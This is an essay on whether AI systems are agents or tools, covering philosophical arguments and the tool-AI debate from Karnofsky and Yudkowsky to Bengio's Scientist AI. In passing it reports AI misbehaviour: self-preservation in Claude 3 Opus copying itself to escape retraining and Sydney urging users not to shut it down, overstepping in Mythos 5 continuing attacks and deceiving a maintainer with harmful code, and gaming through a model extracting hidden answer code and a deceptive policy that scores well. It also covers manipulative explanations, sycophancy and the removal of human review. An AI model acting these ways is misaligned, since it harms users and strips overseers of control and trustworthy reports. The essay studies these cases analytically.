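These results refute the claim that a machine can never do anything new. The model found a proof that nobody knew, although somebody knew how to order it to look for one. One could object that the model only worked out what was implicit in the axioms. But the same would have been true of a proof by Moshkovitz, and nobody would have denied that she had originated something.

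The proofs do not show that the model had purposes of its own. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that people posed about 4,000 problems, so the model didn't decide that the Unique Games Conjecture was worth settling. Producing new knowledge isn't enough to make something an agent either. Galileo's telescope revealed unknown moons, but it was still a tool. A search that drops unpromising steps and tries others would be better evidence of agency, but OpenAI published the prompts and a summary of the model's attempts for only ten of the proofs.

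Turing compared a machine that merely responds to an idea to a piano string, which sounds when the hammer strikes it and then falls silent. He asked whether a machine could instead develop an idea, much as a single neutron from outside sets off a reaction that keeps growing in a large enough atomic pile. Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026) reports that almost all the results came from one agent given one prompt, which seems much closer to the pile than to the piano string. A defender of the tool view can still reply that the prompt, like the first neutron, came from outside.

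### Goals from outside

Rehak (2025), in *AI Narrative Breakdown*, takes roughly this position. He holds that AI systems get their "intentions" from outside and are complex tools that carry out someone else's purpose. When a chatbot behaves unpredictably, it is because its developers built in some randomness, and when a system fails to do its job, its makers adjust it. In a general form, the argument is:

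1. A machine's goals come from the people who make and use it.
2. A goal that comes from outside a system is not the system's own.
3. Something with no goals of its own can only be a tool.
4. So a machine can only be a tool.

Rehak's own claim is narrower than the general form of the argument, which would apply to every possible machine. He says his claim holds "as long as there is no AGI" (artificial general intelligence), which he doubts anyone can build with present computer designs.

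The first premise is mostly true of present systems. The most likely exception is a byproduct of training, such as the excessive weight Mythos 5 gave to finishing its task. Rehak would probably call that an error, and perhaps it was, but anyone who calls it an error concedes that nobody intended it.

The second premise is much weaker, because human goals also come from outside. Evolution made us want water and fear heights. Our parents and neighbours gave us our first language, our manners and often our religion or ambitions, without asking us. If only goals that started inside a person counted as their own, hardly anyone would have any.

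A goal that someone else intended for us can still become our own. This is a reply to the objection that evolution has no intentions, so our thirst was never somebody else's goal in the way a coding agent's task is. Suppose a father wants his daughter to become a doctor and steers her towards it throughout her childhood. At thirty she works nights in an emergency ward and would be miserable if she had to stop. The goal began as his and has become hers because of how it works now: it guides what she does when he isn't there, it fits with other things she cares about, and she could give it up if she found good reason to.

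Organisations are a similar case. A charity's founders decide its purpose, but it may pursue that purpose long after they have died. The philosopher Kendy Hess, whom List quotes, denies that such bodies are puppets controlled by outsiders. She argues that they act from their own "actional springs" and respond to reasons themselves.

It also seems odd that origin alone could determine whether a machine has goals. Suppose two garden robots are identical, but an engineer built one and a lightning strike assembled the other in a scrapyard. Both look for dry soil, fetch water and find a way round the fence. If a goal doesn't count when it comes from someone else, the scrapyard robot may have goals while the engineer's robot has none. Some philosophers, such as Ruth Millikan, do think that a thing's history helps determine its purposes. But on their view, a state gets its purpose from a history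 of selection, and training is arguably such a history.

Origin matters more in cases of manipulation, which Sekatskaya discusses in connection with free will. Suppose a hypnotist makes a man want to rob a bank. Most of us would say the man isn't acting freely and would blame the hypnotist. Yet the man still studies the building, buys a mask and runs when the alarm goes off. He chooses his actions for the sake of a goal, as an agent does. The hypnotist has taken away his freedom, and probably his responsibility.

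The same reply can be made to Rehak's point about makers adjusting their systems. Trainers correct guide dogs, and employers retrain staff. A developer can go further and replace a model's goals overnight, which nobody can do to the doctor, so a model's goals are less secure than hers. But if a surgeon could replace the doctor's goals, she would still have been an agent until the operation.

The argument therefore fails at its second premise. A defender could say that a goal is a system's own only if the system can reflect on it, or only if something is at stake for the system. Either requirement is better than requiring the goal to have the right origin, but each needs its own argument.

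### No intentions

Deborah Johnson has argued since 2006 that computers lack the right states of mind. On her account, the behaviour of computers meets four of the five traditional conditions for moral agency but can never meet the other:

1. A moral agent's behaviour comes from an intending to act, which arises from the agent's freedom.
2. Once people have built a computer and put it to use, it behaves from necessity.
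3. So a computer has no intendings to act.
4. So a computer cannot be a moral agent.

Johnson also holds that computers have no mental states, but the argument about intendings is meant to work even for someone who describes computers as having them.

Johnson's conclusion concerns moral agency, and she distinguishes computers from hammers. Tollon explains in *Moral Agents or Mindless Machines?* that, for Johnson, a hammer contains no trace of the task someone will use it for, whereas a search engine has its designers' intentions built into it. She also allows that computers can act on our behalf. In *Computers as Surrogate Agents*, Johnson and Powers (2009) compare them with people who act for others, such as a stockbroker who sells a client's shares. But Johnson argues that doing the same job doesn't make two things morally alike. A traffic light and a police officer can both direct cars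 through a junction, but only the officer can be at fault for waving a lorry into a cyclist.

If human brains also behave from necessity, then humans have no free intendings either, and the second premise of Johnson's argument excludes them as well as machines. If human brains do not, Johnson needs to say what human freedom consists of and why no machine could have it. Tollon objects that this brings the debate about free will, which may never be settled, into a question about machines.

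List tries to answer the question about machines without first settling that debate. He says that something has free will if it meets three conditions:

- It is an intentional agent, acting towards goals on the basis of states such as beliefs and desires.
- It has alternative possibilities to choose from.
- Those states control what it does. Without the intention it would not have acted, and with the same intention in similar circumstances it would act again.

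A deterministic machine seems unable to meet the second condition, since the exact state of its circuits allows only one next step. List replies that what is possible depends on the level at which we describe a system. Given the position of every particle in a diner's body, perhaps she can order only one drink. Given only that she is thirsty, dislikes alcohol and has a menu, she could order juice or water. We explain her choice at the second level, so List thinks the possibilities at that level are the ones that matter. The same reasoning applies to a computer. He also notes that almost 60% of philosophers in a recent survey said that free will is compatible with determinism.

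By itself, this move includes too much. A die described only as a cube that someone has thrown has six possible results, but it doesn't choose between them. List's other two conditions exclude the die because it has no goal and no intention that affects how it lands. These conditions can also be tested. In the replays, Mythos 5 kept attacking as long as it had its goal and no order to stop, which supports half of the condition about control. Supporting the other half would require showing that it stops when it no longer has the goal.

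List does not claim that any present AI system has free will. He does not attribute it to the chess program, because we can explain its moves just as well by treating them as the output of a fixed rule. In his view, waiting for a prompt would not by itself rule out free will, since a hibernating animal is still an agent when it wakes up.

In 2004, Luciano Floridi and Jeff Sanders rejected Johnson's first premise. They held that whether something is an agent depends on the level of analysis, and that a moral agent need not have free will or mental states. In a passage that List quotes, they said that some artificial agents could have acted differently had they chosen differently, and could have chosen differently because they are interactive, informed, autonomous and adaptive. Johnson would answer that they have changed the meaning of "moral agent". They probably have, but their account still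 describes things that act, and her argument does not show that computers cannot be among them.

In *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, Keshet (2026) makes a version of this argument about language models. He argues that moral responsibility requires an agent that can commit itself to something, as we do when we make a promise. Such an agent must be able to recognise its actions as its own, and its thoughts must have "intrinsic intentionality", meaning they are about something for the agent itself and not just for an observer. If a woman thinks there is a dog in the yard and there isn't, she is mistaken. A thermometer that reads 22 degrees in a freezing room has malfunctioned, but it isn't mistaken, because the number means something only to us. Keshet considers language models to be like the thermometer in this respect and concludes that they are not appropriate subjects of moral responsibility.

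The title refers to how these models produce text. At each step the model gives every possible next word, or piece of a word, a score z, and the software turns the scores into probabilities:

p<sub>i</sub> = exp(z<sub>i</sub>/T) / Σ<sub>j</sub> exp(z<sub>j</sub>/T)

It then draws one at random. T is the "temperature", which controls how much chance affects the result. Suppose a coding agent is about to write a command, and the only candidates are "test", with a score of 2, and "delete", with a score of 0. The software picks "test" 88% of the time at a temperature of 1, and 98% of the time at 0.5. Developers can also remove chance by having the software always pick the word with the highest score.

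Keshet is right that drawing a word at random is not making a choice, so the variation in a chatbot's answers does not show that it is free. But the software scores the possible words before it draws one, and removing chance would not change those scores. If anything in the process deserves to be called choosing, it is whatever made "test" score higher than "delete". The argument about sampling therefore leaves the main question open.

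To settle it, Keshet describes what produces the scores. He says models learn to predict the next word of human text and acquire only its statistical regularities. This leaves out the later training with rewards, which makes a coding model's scores also reflect what has worked. He allows that models can generate several lines of reasoning and select among them, but denies that they recognise reasons as reasons. As an example, he describes a model that tells one user to keep promises, helps another to justify breaking one, and cannot reconcile the two. Such inconsistency is a good reason not to rely on the model's word. But people also say incompatible things to different audiences, and we usually call them insincere or muddled, not incapable of action.

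The requirement of intrinsic intentionality is harder to assess, because "for the agent itself" is ambiguous. It might mean that the system uses a state to guide its behaviour and corrects the state when it turns out to be wrong. A coding agent does this when it fails to find a file in the folder it had recorded and updates its notes, whereas a thermometer cannot detect that its reading is wrong. Or the phrase might mean that there is something it is like to have the state. Keshet then needs the further premise that agents must be conscious. List denies this premise, and it is not obvious even for human action, since we are barely aware of much of what we do while driving a familiar road.

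Sekatskaya starts from the opposite assumption, that a mental state is defined by its function, whatever material performs it. She sets out five criteria for a digital agent.

| Criterion | What it requires | Sekatskaya's view of current models |
|---|---|---|
| Self-preservation | Keeps track of its own continued operation and protects it | Met to some degree |
| Starting actions itself | Acts without waiting for a request | Missing from most publicly available models |
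| Continuity over time | Beliefs, intentions and dispositions carry over | Present within a conversation |
| Weak responsiveness to reasons | Would recognise a sufficient reason to act otherwise in some situation, and act on it | Arguably met |
| A stable personality | Core values and preferences guide how it changes | A matter for future systems |

She calls current reasoning models "emergent agents" and expects later models to meet all five. The second row is already out of date for products such as OpenAI's dots. The evidence from Mythos 5 on the fourth is mixed, because it usually stopped its attack when ordered to, but not when it learned that its target was a real person.

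Her evidence for self-preservation comes mainly from a 2024 experiment by Greenblatt and colleagues on an older model, Claude 3 Opus. In one setting where new training threatened its values, the model tried to copy itself elsewhere in 35 to 80% of runs, compared with 0.5% when it had no information about new training. But the model may have been protecting its values more than its existence. People can also act against their own survival, so it is unclear why an agent needs this drive.

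The argument from mental states is strongest when it concerns responsibility. No current system clearly understands its conduct as something it must answer for, and Keshet gives good reasons to think that fluent moral language does not change this. The argument is much weaker against machines in general, because Keshet's case depends on how one family of systems works, and Johnson's depends on a claim about necessity that may also apply to humans.

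### No living body

Tell someone that a coding agent "wants" its tests to pass, and they may reply that it wouldn't care if they all failed. The enactive tradition, which grew out of the work of the Chilean biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela, develops this thought into an argument:

1. An agent has goals only if something matters to it.
2. Things matter only to a system that has to keep itself in existence through its own activity.
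3. Computers do not keep themselves in existence.
4. So computers have no goals, and are not agents.

Barandiaran and colleagues' conditions for agency belong to this tradition. The biologist Johannes Jaeger makes a related argument that organisms can set their own goals because they make themselves, while algorithms get their goals from people. He adds that an organism has no software separable from its body and lives in a world where problems are rarely well defined.

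This argument explains why a goal's source might matter, which the argument from derived goals does not. A bacterium that stops finding food falls apart, so failure leaves it worse off. A coding agent can fail repeatedly without any change to its weights. Its owner can also pause it for a year or run a thousand copies, and none of this seems to make any difference to the agent.

The third premise is true of present designs, since factories make the chips, power companies supply the electricity and engineers repair the servers. But it isn't true of all possible machines. Someone might build a robot that found its own energy, replaced its worn parts and broke down for good if it stopped doing so. The robot would be an artifact, and by the standard of the second premise things could matter to it. Researchers often limit their claims accordingly. Farnsworth, quoted by List, writes that "present-day"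 robots lack free will mainly because they are not "Kantian wholes", meaning systems whose parts exist by means of one another and for the sake of the whole. Jaeger considers it extremely unlikely that algorithms will become true agents, but does not say it is impossible.

A stricter defender could require metabolism, the chemistry by which cells build and repair themselves, which would exclude the robot. This still would not show that everything people make must be a tool, because a cell that biologists assembled from chemicals would be alive. The defender would have to conclude only that *non-living* machines cannot be agents, and then explain why the chemistry matters when another mechanism does the same repairs.

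The second premise deserves more doubt than it usually gets. A patient in intensive care may depend on a ventilator, a dialysis machine and a feeding tube. She maintains far less of herself than she did before, but she is no less of an agent when she writes a note asking to see her brother. Defenders can point out that her cells still maintain themselves, but seeing her brother is not a goal her cells have. Staying alive also seems to explain little about many of her other goals, such as finishing a novel or settling an old quarrel. Even if goals could only have begun in creatures that had to stay alive, that leaves open whether something without that need could be an agent now.

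Turing did not think the lack of an ordinary body would matter much. His child machine would have no legs and might have no eyes, but he cited Helen Keller, who was deaf and blind, as proof that education can succeed if teacher and pupil have some way of communicating. Her example supports his point about learning, but it is a weaker answer to the enactive tradition, because she had a living body and plenty at stake.

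The biological argument is the best of the four because it identifies a real difference between organisms and today's computers and gives a reason why that difference might matter. It supports the view that nothing matters to a coding agent. But the further claim that the agent doesn't *act* depends on a definition of agency that most people have no other reason to adopt, and even then the conclusion covers only machines that do not maintain themselves.

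### Agents, moral agents and blame

Johnson and Keshet argue that machines are not moral agents. Something can be an agent without being a moral agent, like the two-year-old who hides the car keys, but people often hear the argument as a claim that machines are not agents at all. In *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026) offer the term "agentic tool" for a system that pursues specified goals and acts with some independence, while people still set its objectives and the conditions in which it works. The term does not imply that the system has intentions like ours or bears moral responsibility. It fits the coding agent well, and it would be a contradiction if nothing could be both a tool and an agent.

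Many people resist calling AI systems "agents" because they fear companies will use the word to avoid responsibility. Rehak says that describing these systems as independent agents diverts attention from the organisations that program, buy and deploy them. Keshet likewise wants responsibility to stay with designers, users and institutions. Freire and colleagues suggest that even grammar may contribute, since "ChatGPT says that Paris is the capital of France" makes the program sound like a speaker. The fear is reasonable, because Air Canada has already argued, in effect, that its chatbot was responsible for its own actions.

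But blame can be hard to assign even when no one treats a machine as an agent. In the 1980s, the Therac-25, a computer-controlled radiation machine, gave massive overdoses to six patients, three of whom later died. Investigators found software errors, poor testing, a badly designed display and weak follow-up of earlier reports. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they still found it hard to blame any one person, because so many people had contributed. Philosophers call this the problem of many hands. Calling the machine only a tool would not have settled which of those people should be held responsible for the deaths.

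The philosopher Andreas Matthias argued in 2004 that the less people can control what a machine does, the less reasonable it is to hold them responsible for it, so there may be nobody to hold responsible for some harms. This gap would depend on how much control people have, not on whether the machine has goals, so it could arise even with a learning system that meets no serious definition of agency. A company that releases a machine it cannot control would still be responsible for the decision to release it.

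The worry about blame is therefore a good reason to be careful about who answers for a machine's actions, but it is not evidence about what the machine is. If a five-year-old throws a stone through a neighbour's window, her parents will probably pay for the glass, but that doesn't mean she wasn't aiming at it.

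## Whether advanced AI can be kept as a tool by choice

If nothing about machines in general prevents them from becoming agents, people who want them to remain tools will have to keep them that way. In 2012 Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, suggested that very capable AI could be a "tool AI", which works out and displays options but leaves any action to people. The suggestion, which a reader reposted as *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 2*, was part of his critique of the Singularity Institute, a nonprofit that expected such AI to pursue goals and wanted to work out how to make those goals safe. Karnofsky replied that the AI might not need goals.

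This sense of "tool" is narrower than "something a person uses as a means to an end." A coding agent that works all night is its owner's tool in the broad sense, but it isn't a tool AI, because it acts on its own commands. Karnofsky asked whether people could have very capable AI and still take all the actions themselves.

### Google Maps and the two instruction sets

Karnofsky's model was Google Maps. It considers several routes, scores them on things such as distance and likely traffic, and displays the best one. A driver who dislikes the route can change the settings and get another. The program has nothing to gain by tricking her. Karnofsky contrasted two sets of instructions:

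- A tool AI calculates which action would maximise some quantity, given the data it has. It then summarises the calculation for the user, including the likely results and other actions that would score well.
- An agent makes the same calculation and then carries out the action.

The proposal assumes that programmers can separate the two steps, keeping the calculation and replacing "carry it out" with "display it". Karnofsky thought this was possible with nearly all modern software. IBM's Watson, for example, answered questions aloud on the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, but could equally have listed its best candidate answers with a score for each. He also suspected, without great confidence, that the steps were separable in intelligence generally, since anything that chooses an action has to consider and score the options first. He concluded that tool AI should be "our default picture" of how artificial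 general intelligence would work.

Some people had told Karnofsky that a tool AI would need to gather data, which is already a kind of action. He answered that it could treat its data as fixed and, if more would help, explain what to collect and why. Others expected advanced AI to come from programs that rewrite themselves. Karnofsky thought engineers could put a tool AI through a set number of rounds of improvement and get a better tool AI.

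Present systems partly support the assumption that choosing an action and carrying it out are separate steps. A developer can change the code that runs a coding agent's commands so that it shows each command to a person instead of running it. But the way a language model chooses an action is not the transparent calculation that Karnofsky described. Nobody wrote down a quantity for the model to maximise, and engineers only partly understand how it arrives at its answers.

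### Choosing what to tell the user

In *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'* (2012), Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Singularity Institute, argued that tool AI would need much the same safety work as an agent, because explaining things to the user sounds harmless but involves a lot of the difficulty. He did not claim that tool AI was impossible.

A map can display a route because drivers already know what routes are. Other outputs are harder to explain. If a player asks a chess computer why it recommends a pawn move, the full answer is a tree of billions of possible continuations. An AI might also propose a DNA sequence for a protein that cures cancer, and no human could verify that the protein would fold as promised. Someone therefore has to specify what counts as a good explanation, and the AI will search for explanations that meet the specification. If the specification concerns how readers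 respond, the AI is acting on people by choosing its words for their effects.

Yudkowsky illustrated the danger with an example from the commenter Viliam_Bur. A patient asks for the cheapest way to get rid of his disease. Suppose the AI predicts what he will do after reading each possible report, and scores each report by the predicted result. The figures below for the two treatments are invented.

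| Report | What the patient does | Chance that the disease is gone | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Have the operation." | Has the operation | 90% | $40,000 |
| "Try these tablets." | Takes the tablets | 60% | $2,000 |
| "You will die soon, whatever you do." | Kills himself | 100% | $0 |

The last report does best on both counts. Requiring the AI to make accurate predictions doesn't rule out that report, because its prediction comes true once the patient believes it. If engineers told the AI to aim for whatever outcome is good for the patient, it might tell him something false to bring that outcome about, and if they told it to make him happy, it might persuade him to take drugs.

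The tool AI Karnofsky described would not produce the fatal report, because it scores treatments and not reports. It would rank the operation and the tablets and show them in a standard format. This defence works as long as the plans are simple enough for such a format. *Tools versus agents* (Armstrong, 2012) considers plans that are too complex for one. An effective plan for curing all disease might include steps such as funding a certain laboratory or emailing a certain politician, and the user would depend on the AI's summary to learn what those steps would lead to. If a good summary is one that people will later agree with, a plan that rewires their minds to agree would score very well. Asking people to compare summaries would not solve this, because they wouldn't know what was being summarised. Engineers could check a few summaries in detail, but Armstrong thought this would add little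 security.

Chatbots have a mild version of the problem, because training them on people's approval selects answers for their effect on the reader. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) connects this to sycophancy, the tendency of models to tell users what they want to hear. A chatbot that only displays text can therefore still steer its user.

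Yudkowsky also disputed Karnofsky's claim that software normally makes suggestions and waits for approval. A computer reallocates memory without the user's permission, and a car adjusts its fuel mix without input from the driver. Factory robots move parts, and trading programs place orders within microseconds. People notice the software they interact with, which is a small and unrepresentative part of the total. This is a good objection to the claim that software waits for approval by default, but it doesn't show that software has to act without approval.

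A commenter on Karnofsky's proposal imagined a tool AI that displays its recommended action: "press Enter for achieving peace". In this scenario, only crickets are left two years later because the user approved the plan, as the proposal requires, without understanding it.

### When the best plan is an agent

Armstrong (2014) argued in *Tools want to become agents* that even an honest search for plans could lead to an agent. Suppose a charity asks a tool AI for the best way to rid a region of malaria with the money, staff and equipment it has. The AI is part of that equipment, and perhaps the most capable part. A plan in which staff read its advice, discuss it and then act may well do worse than one in which the AI orders the mosquito nets and schedules the lorries itself. The best plan could then be to turn the AI into an agent with the charity's goal. This might not be explicit in the plan.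 It could involve copying the software into another system, or the charity might consult the AI so often, and follow its advice so closely, that the AI effectively ran the project.

Armstrong's title uses "want" loosely, because the argument doesn't depend on the AI wanting anything. Agents are useful, so a search for useful plans tends to find plans that use them. A management consultant might likewise recommend robots without having any interest in them.

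The charity can always refuse, provided it understands what it is refusing. One commenter objected that Google Maps, asked for the way to Tunbridge Wells, does not give directions to Timbuktu. A reply conceded that the argument held in a toy example but said the real question was how far it generalised. In harmless everyday cases, a chatbot may well now recommend an agent, for example by advising someone who has to finish a program by Friday to use a coding agent.

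### Speed and the cost of review

The pseudonymous essayist Gwern Branwen gave two reasons to expect agents to displace tool AI in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*. The economic one relies on Amdahl's law, a formula from computing for how much a whole process speeds up when only part of it does. If a person's review takes a share h of the total time, and everything else becomes s times faster, then:

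Speed-up = 1 / (h + (1 − h)/s)

If review takes half the time, h is 0.5 and the speed-up can never exceed 1/0.5, or 2, however large s becomes. Gwern's example is a trading firm in which human oversight causes half the delay in each decision. The firm's program can never run more than twice as fast as it does now, which would be crippling against a rival with no such delay.

The pressure to remove human review grows as machines improve. Suppose a coding agent takes nine hours to write a program and a person takes one hour to review it. If the agent becomes nine times faster, the job takes two hours, and review's share of the time rises from a tenth to half. The employer now has a much stronger reason to do without the reviewer, even though she works as fast as before.

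Gwern adds that people working with a computer may eventually make the results worse. In "advanced chess", where people play with computer help, grandmasters at first chose most of the moves and used the computer to catch blunders. Later the players mainly picked among the computer's suggestions. By about 2007, human mistakes increasingly decided games, some as trivial as clicking the wrong square. He also argues that advice is often a substitute for what people want. A passenger wants to reach her destination, and directions are useful mainly because the car can't yet take her there by itself.

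Amdahl's law can equally be used to argue for keeping the person. If a drug trial lasts six years and a committee spends one week reviewing the AI's choice of drug, removing the committee makes the process only about 0.3% faster. Review adds proportionally far more delay to share trading than to drug trials. Firms can also review only some actions, such as purchases above a certain price. Gwern accepts that regulation and fear of disaster could slow or stop the adoption of agents in some areas, though he thinks the pressure to adopt them will always be there.

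### Learning by choosing

His other argument is that choosing actions makes a system better at learning and inference, not just faster at getting things done. Suppose an engineer knows that a new material fails somewhere within a range of 1,024 degrees, and wants to find the failure temperature to the nearest degree. If she chooses each test based on the last result, she can halve the range every time and finish in ten tests. If she tests at random temperatures, she will need about two thousand tests on average to narrow it down as far. A system that can only learn from data someone else has collected is in the same position as the engineer testing at random, or a worse one.

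Gwern finds the same advantage throughout AI. A program learning to recognise animals from 99 photographs of dogs and one of a cat would do better if it could request more photographs of cats. AlphaGo first learned to predict human moves, but became superhuman by playing against itself and exploring positions that had never come up in human games. A robot arm that moved at random would almost never grip anything, so a recording of its movements would teach a program very little about gripping.

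These examples show that a system forbidden to choose anything would often learn badly, but they don't show that it must be able to send email or spend money. Some of what Gwern calls action, such as deciding which part of a picture to examine, happens entirely inside the computer. Karnofsky allowed his tool AI a fixed set of safe actions for collecting data, and adjusting an oven's temperature would qualify.

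Language models acquired much of their general knowledge by predicting a fixed body of text they did not select, which suggests that this kind of learning can achieve more than Gwern's argument implies. But developers then improved them at tasks such as coding by having them attempt the tasks and rewarding successful attempts, which supports his argument.

### The "trivial proof"

Gwern offers what he calls a trivial proof that the best agent can always match or exceed the best tool AI. An agent can choose to do nothing except communicate, and then it behaves just like a tool AI. So if T is the set of policies open to a tool AI, A is the larger set open to an agent, and V(π) is how well a system does by following policy π:

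max<sub>π in A</sub> V(π) ≥ max<sub>π in T</sub> V(π)

The mathematics is correct, since adding options to a list can't make the best item on it worse. Gwern says the result holds in practice only if the agent has enough data to learn when acting doesn't help and looks far enough ahead to benefit from exploration. He also notes that the formula allows an agent and a tool to be equally intelligent.

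A further condition is that someone can measure V correctly. Suppose the best tool policy is worth 8 and scores 8 on the developer's test. The best agent policy is worth 10 and scores 10, but another agent policy does 50 points' worth of damage and scores 12 through deception. Training that selects the highest score will select the damaging policy, even though the best agent policy is better than the best tool policy. Test scores are sometimes wrong in this way. For example, METR found that a model had extracted hidden code containing the expected answer.

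An employee with a company credit card can do everything an employee without one can do, since the card can go unused. Firms still don't give everyone a card, because they have to consider what employees might do with it as well as the best use they could make of it.

### Services and normal technology

Some writers expect tools to do well even in competition with agents. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), the engineer Eric Drexler proposed a model, comprehensive AI services, in which people could get the benefits of very advanced AI from many systems that each perform a bounded task, without building a single agent that does everything. One service might design a bridge, another check the design for faults and a third estimate the cost, while people decide whether to build it. A set of services could also do the work of improving AI, so progress would not depend on one system rewriting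 itself. Gwern summarises the economic claim as saying that narrow tools will win despite the benefits of agency.

Drexler's model allows some services to be agents with limited tasks, and he took the dangers of agents seriously. *Unfortunately, I think that tool AIs want to become agents* quotes him as saying that the importance of these dangers is "assumed, not debated". The same post argues that anyone who knew how to build a well-behaved general AI, whether or not out of tools, could probably use the same methods to build a badly behaved agent. The post doesn't present this as a reason to abandon the research, since the danger seems to exist whichever approach people take.

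The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor defend a different kind of restraint in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They regard AI as a tool that people can and should control, and they offer this view as a description of current AI, a prediction and a recommendation. They expect AI to spread through the economy over decades, as electricity did, because organisations have to change how they work and are cautious where mistakes could do serious harm. People would then spend more and more of their work directing and supervising AI. They could control it without approving each step, through audits, limited permissions and automatic cut-outs. This answers the argument from Amdahl's law fairly well, although AI controlled in this way would be a tool in the broad sense and not Karnofsky's tool AI.

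Their prediction relies partly on the idea that poorly controlled AI makes too many errors to be worth buying. That is plausible when the buyer suffers from the errors, as Air Canada did when its chatbot misinformed a customer, but less so when the harm falls on someone else. If the maintainer whom Mythos 5 deceived had accepted its harmful code, the people using his software would have been harmed. *Superintelligence and Law* (2026) also reports that a prediction that society would reject autonomous agents until someone could make them credibly safe "has not borne out".

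### An AI without goals

The most ambitious attempt to build a tool AI is now under way in Montreal. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, propose a "Scientist AI" that would understand the world without trying to change it. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of the neural networks behind modern AI, leads the work. He and his colleagues think an AI needs three things to be dangerous in the way they fear:

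- Intelligence, meaning knowledge and the ability to reason with it.
- Affordances, meaning the things it is able to do. A person with locked-in syndrome may be very intelligent but has no affordances, in their view, because she cannot act on the world.
- Goal-directedness, meaning that it prefers one outcome to another when all else is equal, as a chess program prefers winning to losing.

They argue that removing any one of these would eliminate most of the risk of losing control. Their design keeps the intelligence but restricts the other two, in case one restriction fails.

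The central component of Scientist AI, the predictor, takes a statement and returns the probability that it is true, rather than composing a reply that might please someone. *The Case for Scientist AI*, published by LawZero, the nonprofit that Bengio founded to develop the system, gives the example "It will rain in Montreal on 1 January 2030", for which the predictor returns 0.05.

Two rules are meant to keep goals from developing during training. First, engineers record most of the training text as claims that somebody made. Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues explain in *The Scientist AI* that it is true that Ptolemy wrote that the sun revolves around the earth, even though his claim is false. A predictor trained on such records has to explain why people say things, including when they scheme or lie, which should make it less likely to imitate them. The second rule, called consequence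 invariance, is that training never rewards the predictor for what happens after it gives an answer. LawZero illustrates the danger with a footballer who predicts that Brazil will lose the World Cup and then plays badly for Brazil to make his prediction come true.

In July 2026, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues published a mathematical argument for the design. Roughly, they group all the predictors that training might produce by how well they fit the training objective. Let R be the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group before training, and C the most that training could multiply such a share. Then, at any stage of training:

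Probability of a dangerous predictor ≤ C × R

For illustration, if R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the probability would be at most one in a million. R is expected to be small because a predictor could cause serious harm only by underestimating danger consistently across many questions, which is unlikely to happen by accident. C is expected to be small because nothing in the training rewards such a pattern. Both expectations are reasonable, but the proof doesn't establish the value of either, so LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) proposes experiments to test the assumptions.

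The patient is still a problem for a predictor with no goals. Suppose he has a 10% chance of dying this year if the AI tells him 10%, but would despair and almost certainly die if it told him 99%. Either answer would be accurate once given, so accuracy cannot determine which one the AI gives. The proposed solution is to ask the predictor how likely the patient would be to die if the answer were 10%, 50%, 99% and so on. Separate code, which people can inspect, would then use stated safety rules to choose among the answers that would be accurate if given. This takes the choice away from the predictor, which is what Yudkowsky's objection seemed to call for. Fornasiere and colleagues say that getting accurate answers to these hypothetical questions remains an open problem.

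The surrounding code can also block an answer. In LawZero's example, a user asks whether a procedure will produce a deadly toxin. The predictor estimates a 55% chance that it will. It then estimates a 30% chance that releasing that answer would lead to serious harm, so the code blocks it.

Bengio and his colleagues acknowledge that their argument covers hidden goals in the predictor, but not misuse, unintentional errors or the safety of larger systems that include the predictor. They also don't provide a finished method for sorting the training text. A user could also turn the predictor into an agent by repeatedly asking what an agent would do next, carrying out the answer and reporting the result. The 2025 paper describes this possibility and concludes that technical measures won't be enough without laws and treaties.

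LawZero started in June 2025 with $40 million from donors, according to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*, and was still building its Scientist AI in November 2026, so nobody yet knows whether it can match the leading models. LawZero also says agentic extensions of the predictor are a focus of its current research, so even a group that set out to avoid agents sees a use for them.

### How the 2012 predictions turned out

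For several years, events seemed to favour Karnofsky. The most capable general AI systems were chatbots, which left any action to people. Eleven years after the exchange, Ben West (2023), in *Can we evaluate the "tool versus agent" AGI prediction?*, asked how accurate the predictions had been. One respondent thought both sides had been "fairly wrong", because AI had become much more general than the tool camp expected and yet was "extremely non-agentic". He had expected such general ability to require agency. Others disagreed, and one pointed out that Microsoft's chatbot Sydney had tried to talk users out of shutting it down.

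Early attempts to make agents out of chatbots were mostly disappointing. *AGI isn't just a technology* called language models "marvelously non-agentic" and acknowledged that AutoGPT, a program that ran a model in a loop, had failed on its first public try, but it predicted that this would change once people made a more serious effort.

They did. Coding agents now work for hours, the length of tasks that agents can complete has grown quickly, and OpenAI sells dots to ordinary subscribers. Another respondent said in 2023 that he would count himself very wrong if, five years later, the best systems were still basically autocomplete and could not take long series of actions without humans in the loop, unless people had coordinated to prevent this. The five years end in April 2028, but systems can already take such series of actions.

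Karnofsky was therefore wrong, at least by late 2026, that AI would be built as a tool by default. He was largely right that a tool mode would remain available, since the same model can power a chatbot or a coding agent. Yudkowsky was right that most software would not stop to ask for approval before acting. He was also right to worry about how a tool AI would present its results, since some models flatter their users. His further claim, that a tool AI would need much the same safety work as an agent, is harder to judge because nobody has yet built a tool AI smart enough to test it.

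Gwern's economic argument best matches what has happened. Companies gave AI systems the ability to act as soon as it was reliable enough to sell. But they have not removed people entirely. A dot still needs its user's approval to complete a purchase, which is some evidence for Narayanan and Kapoor's view that businesses will keep controls where mistakes cost money.

### Will not, could not and should not

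In July 2026 an OpenAI employee who posts as "roon" claimed that tool AI would be outcompeted. This is a forecast that advanced AI *will not* stay a tool. People often take such forecasts to mean that it *could not* stay a tool, or that people *should not* try to keep it one, but each of these three claims needs different evidence.

The forecast depends on the rules of the competition. A drug company can't beat its rivals to market by skipping clinical trials, because governments keep untested medicines from being sold. Similarly, a law that required human approval for certain actions would change which AI products could win. Some people had argued to Karnofsky that developers would probably build agents anyway, in a race for power. He replied that, even if this was true, the right response was security measures to stop them. Whether governments will agree on such measures depends on politics,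 and so far the forecast looks more likely to be right than the alternative.

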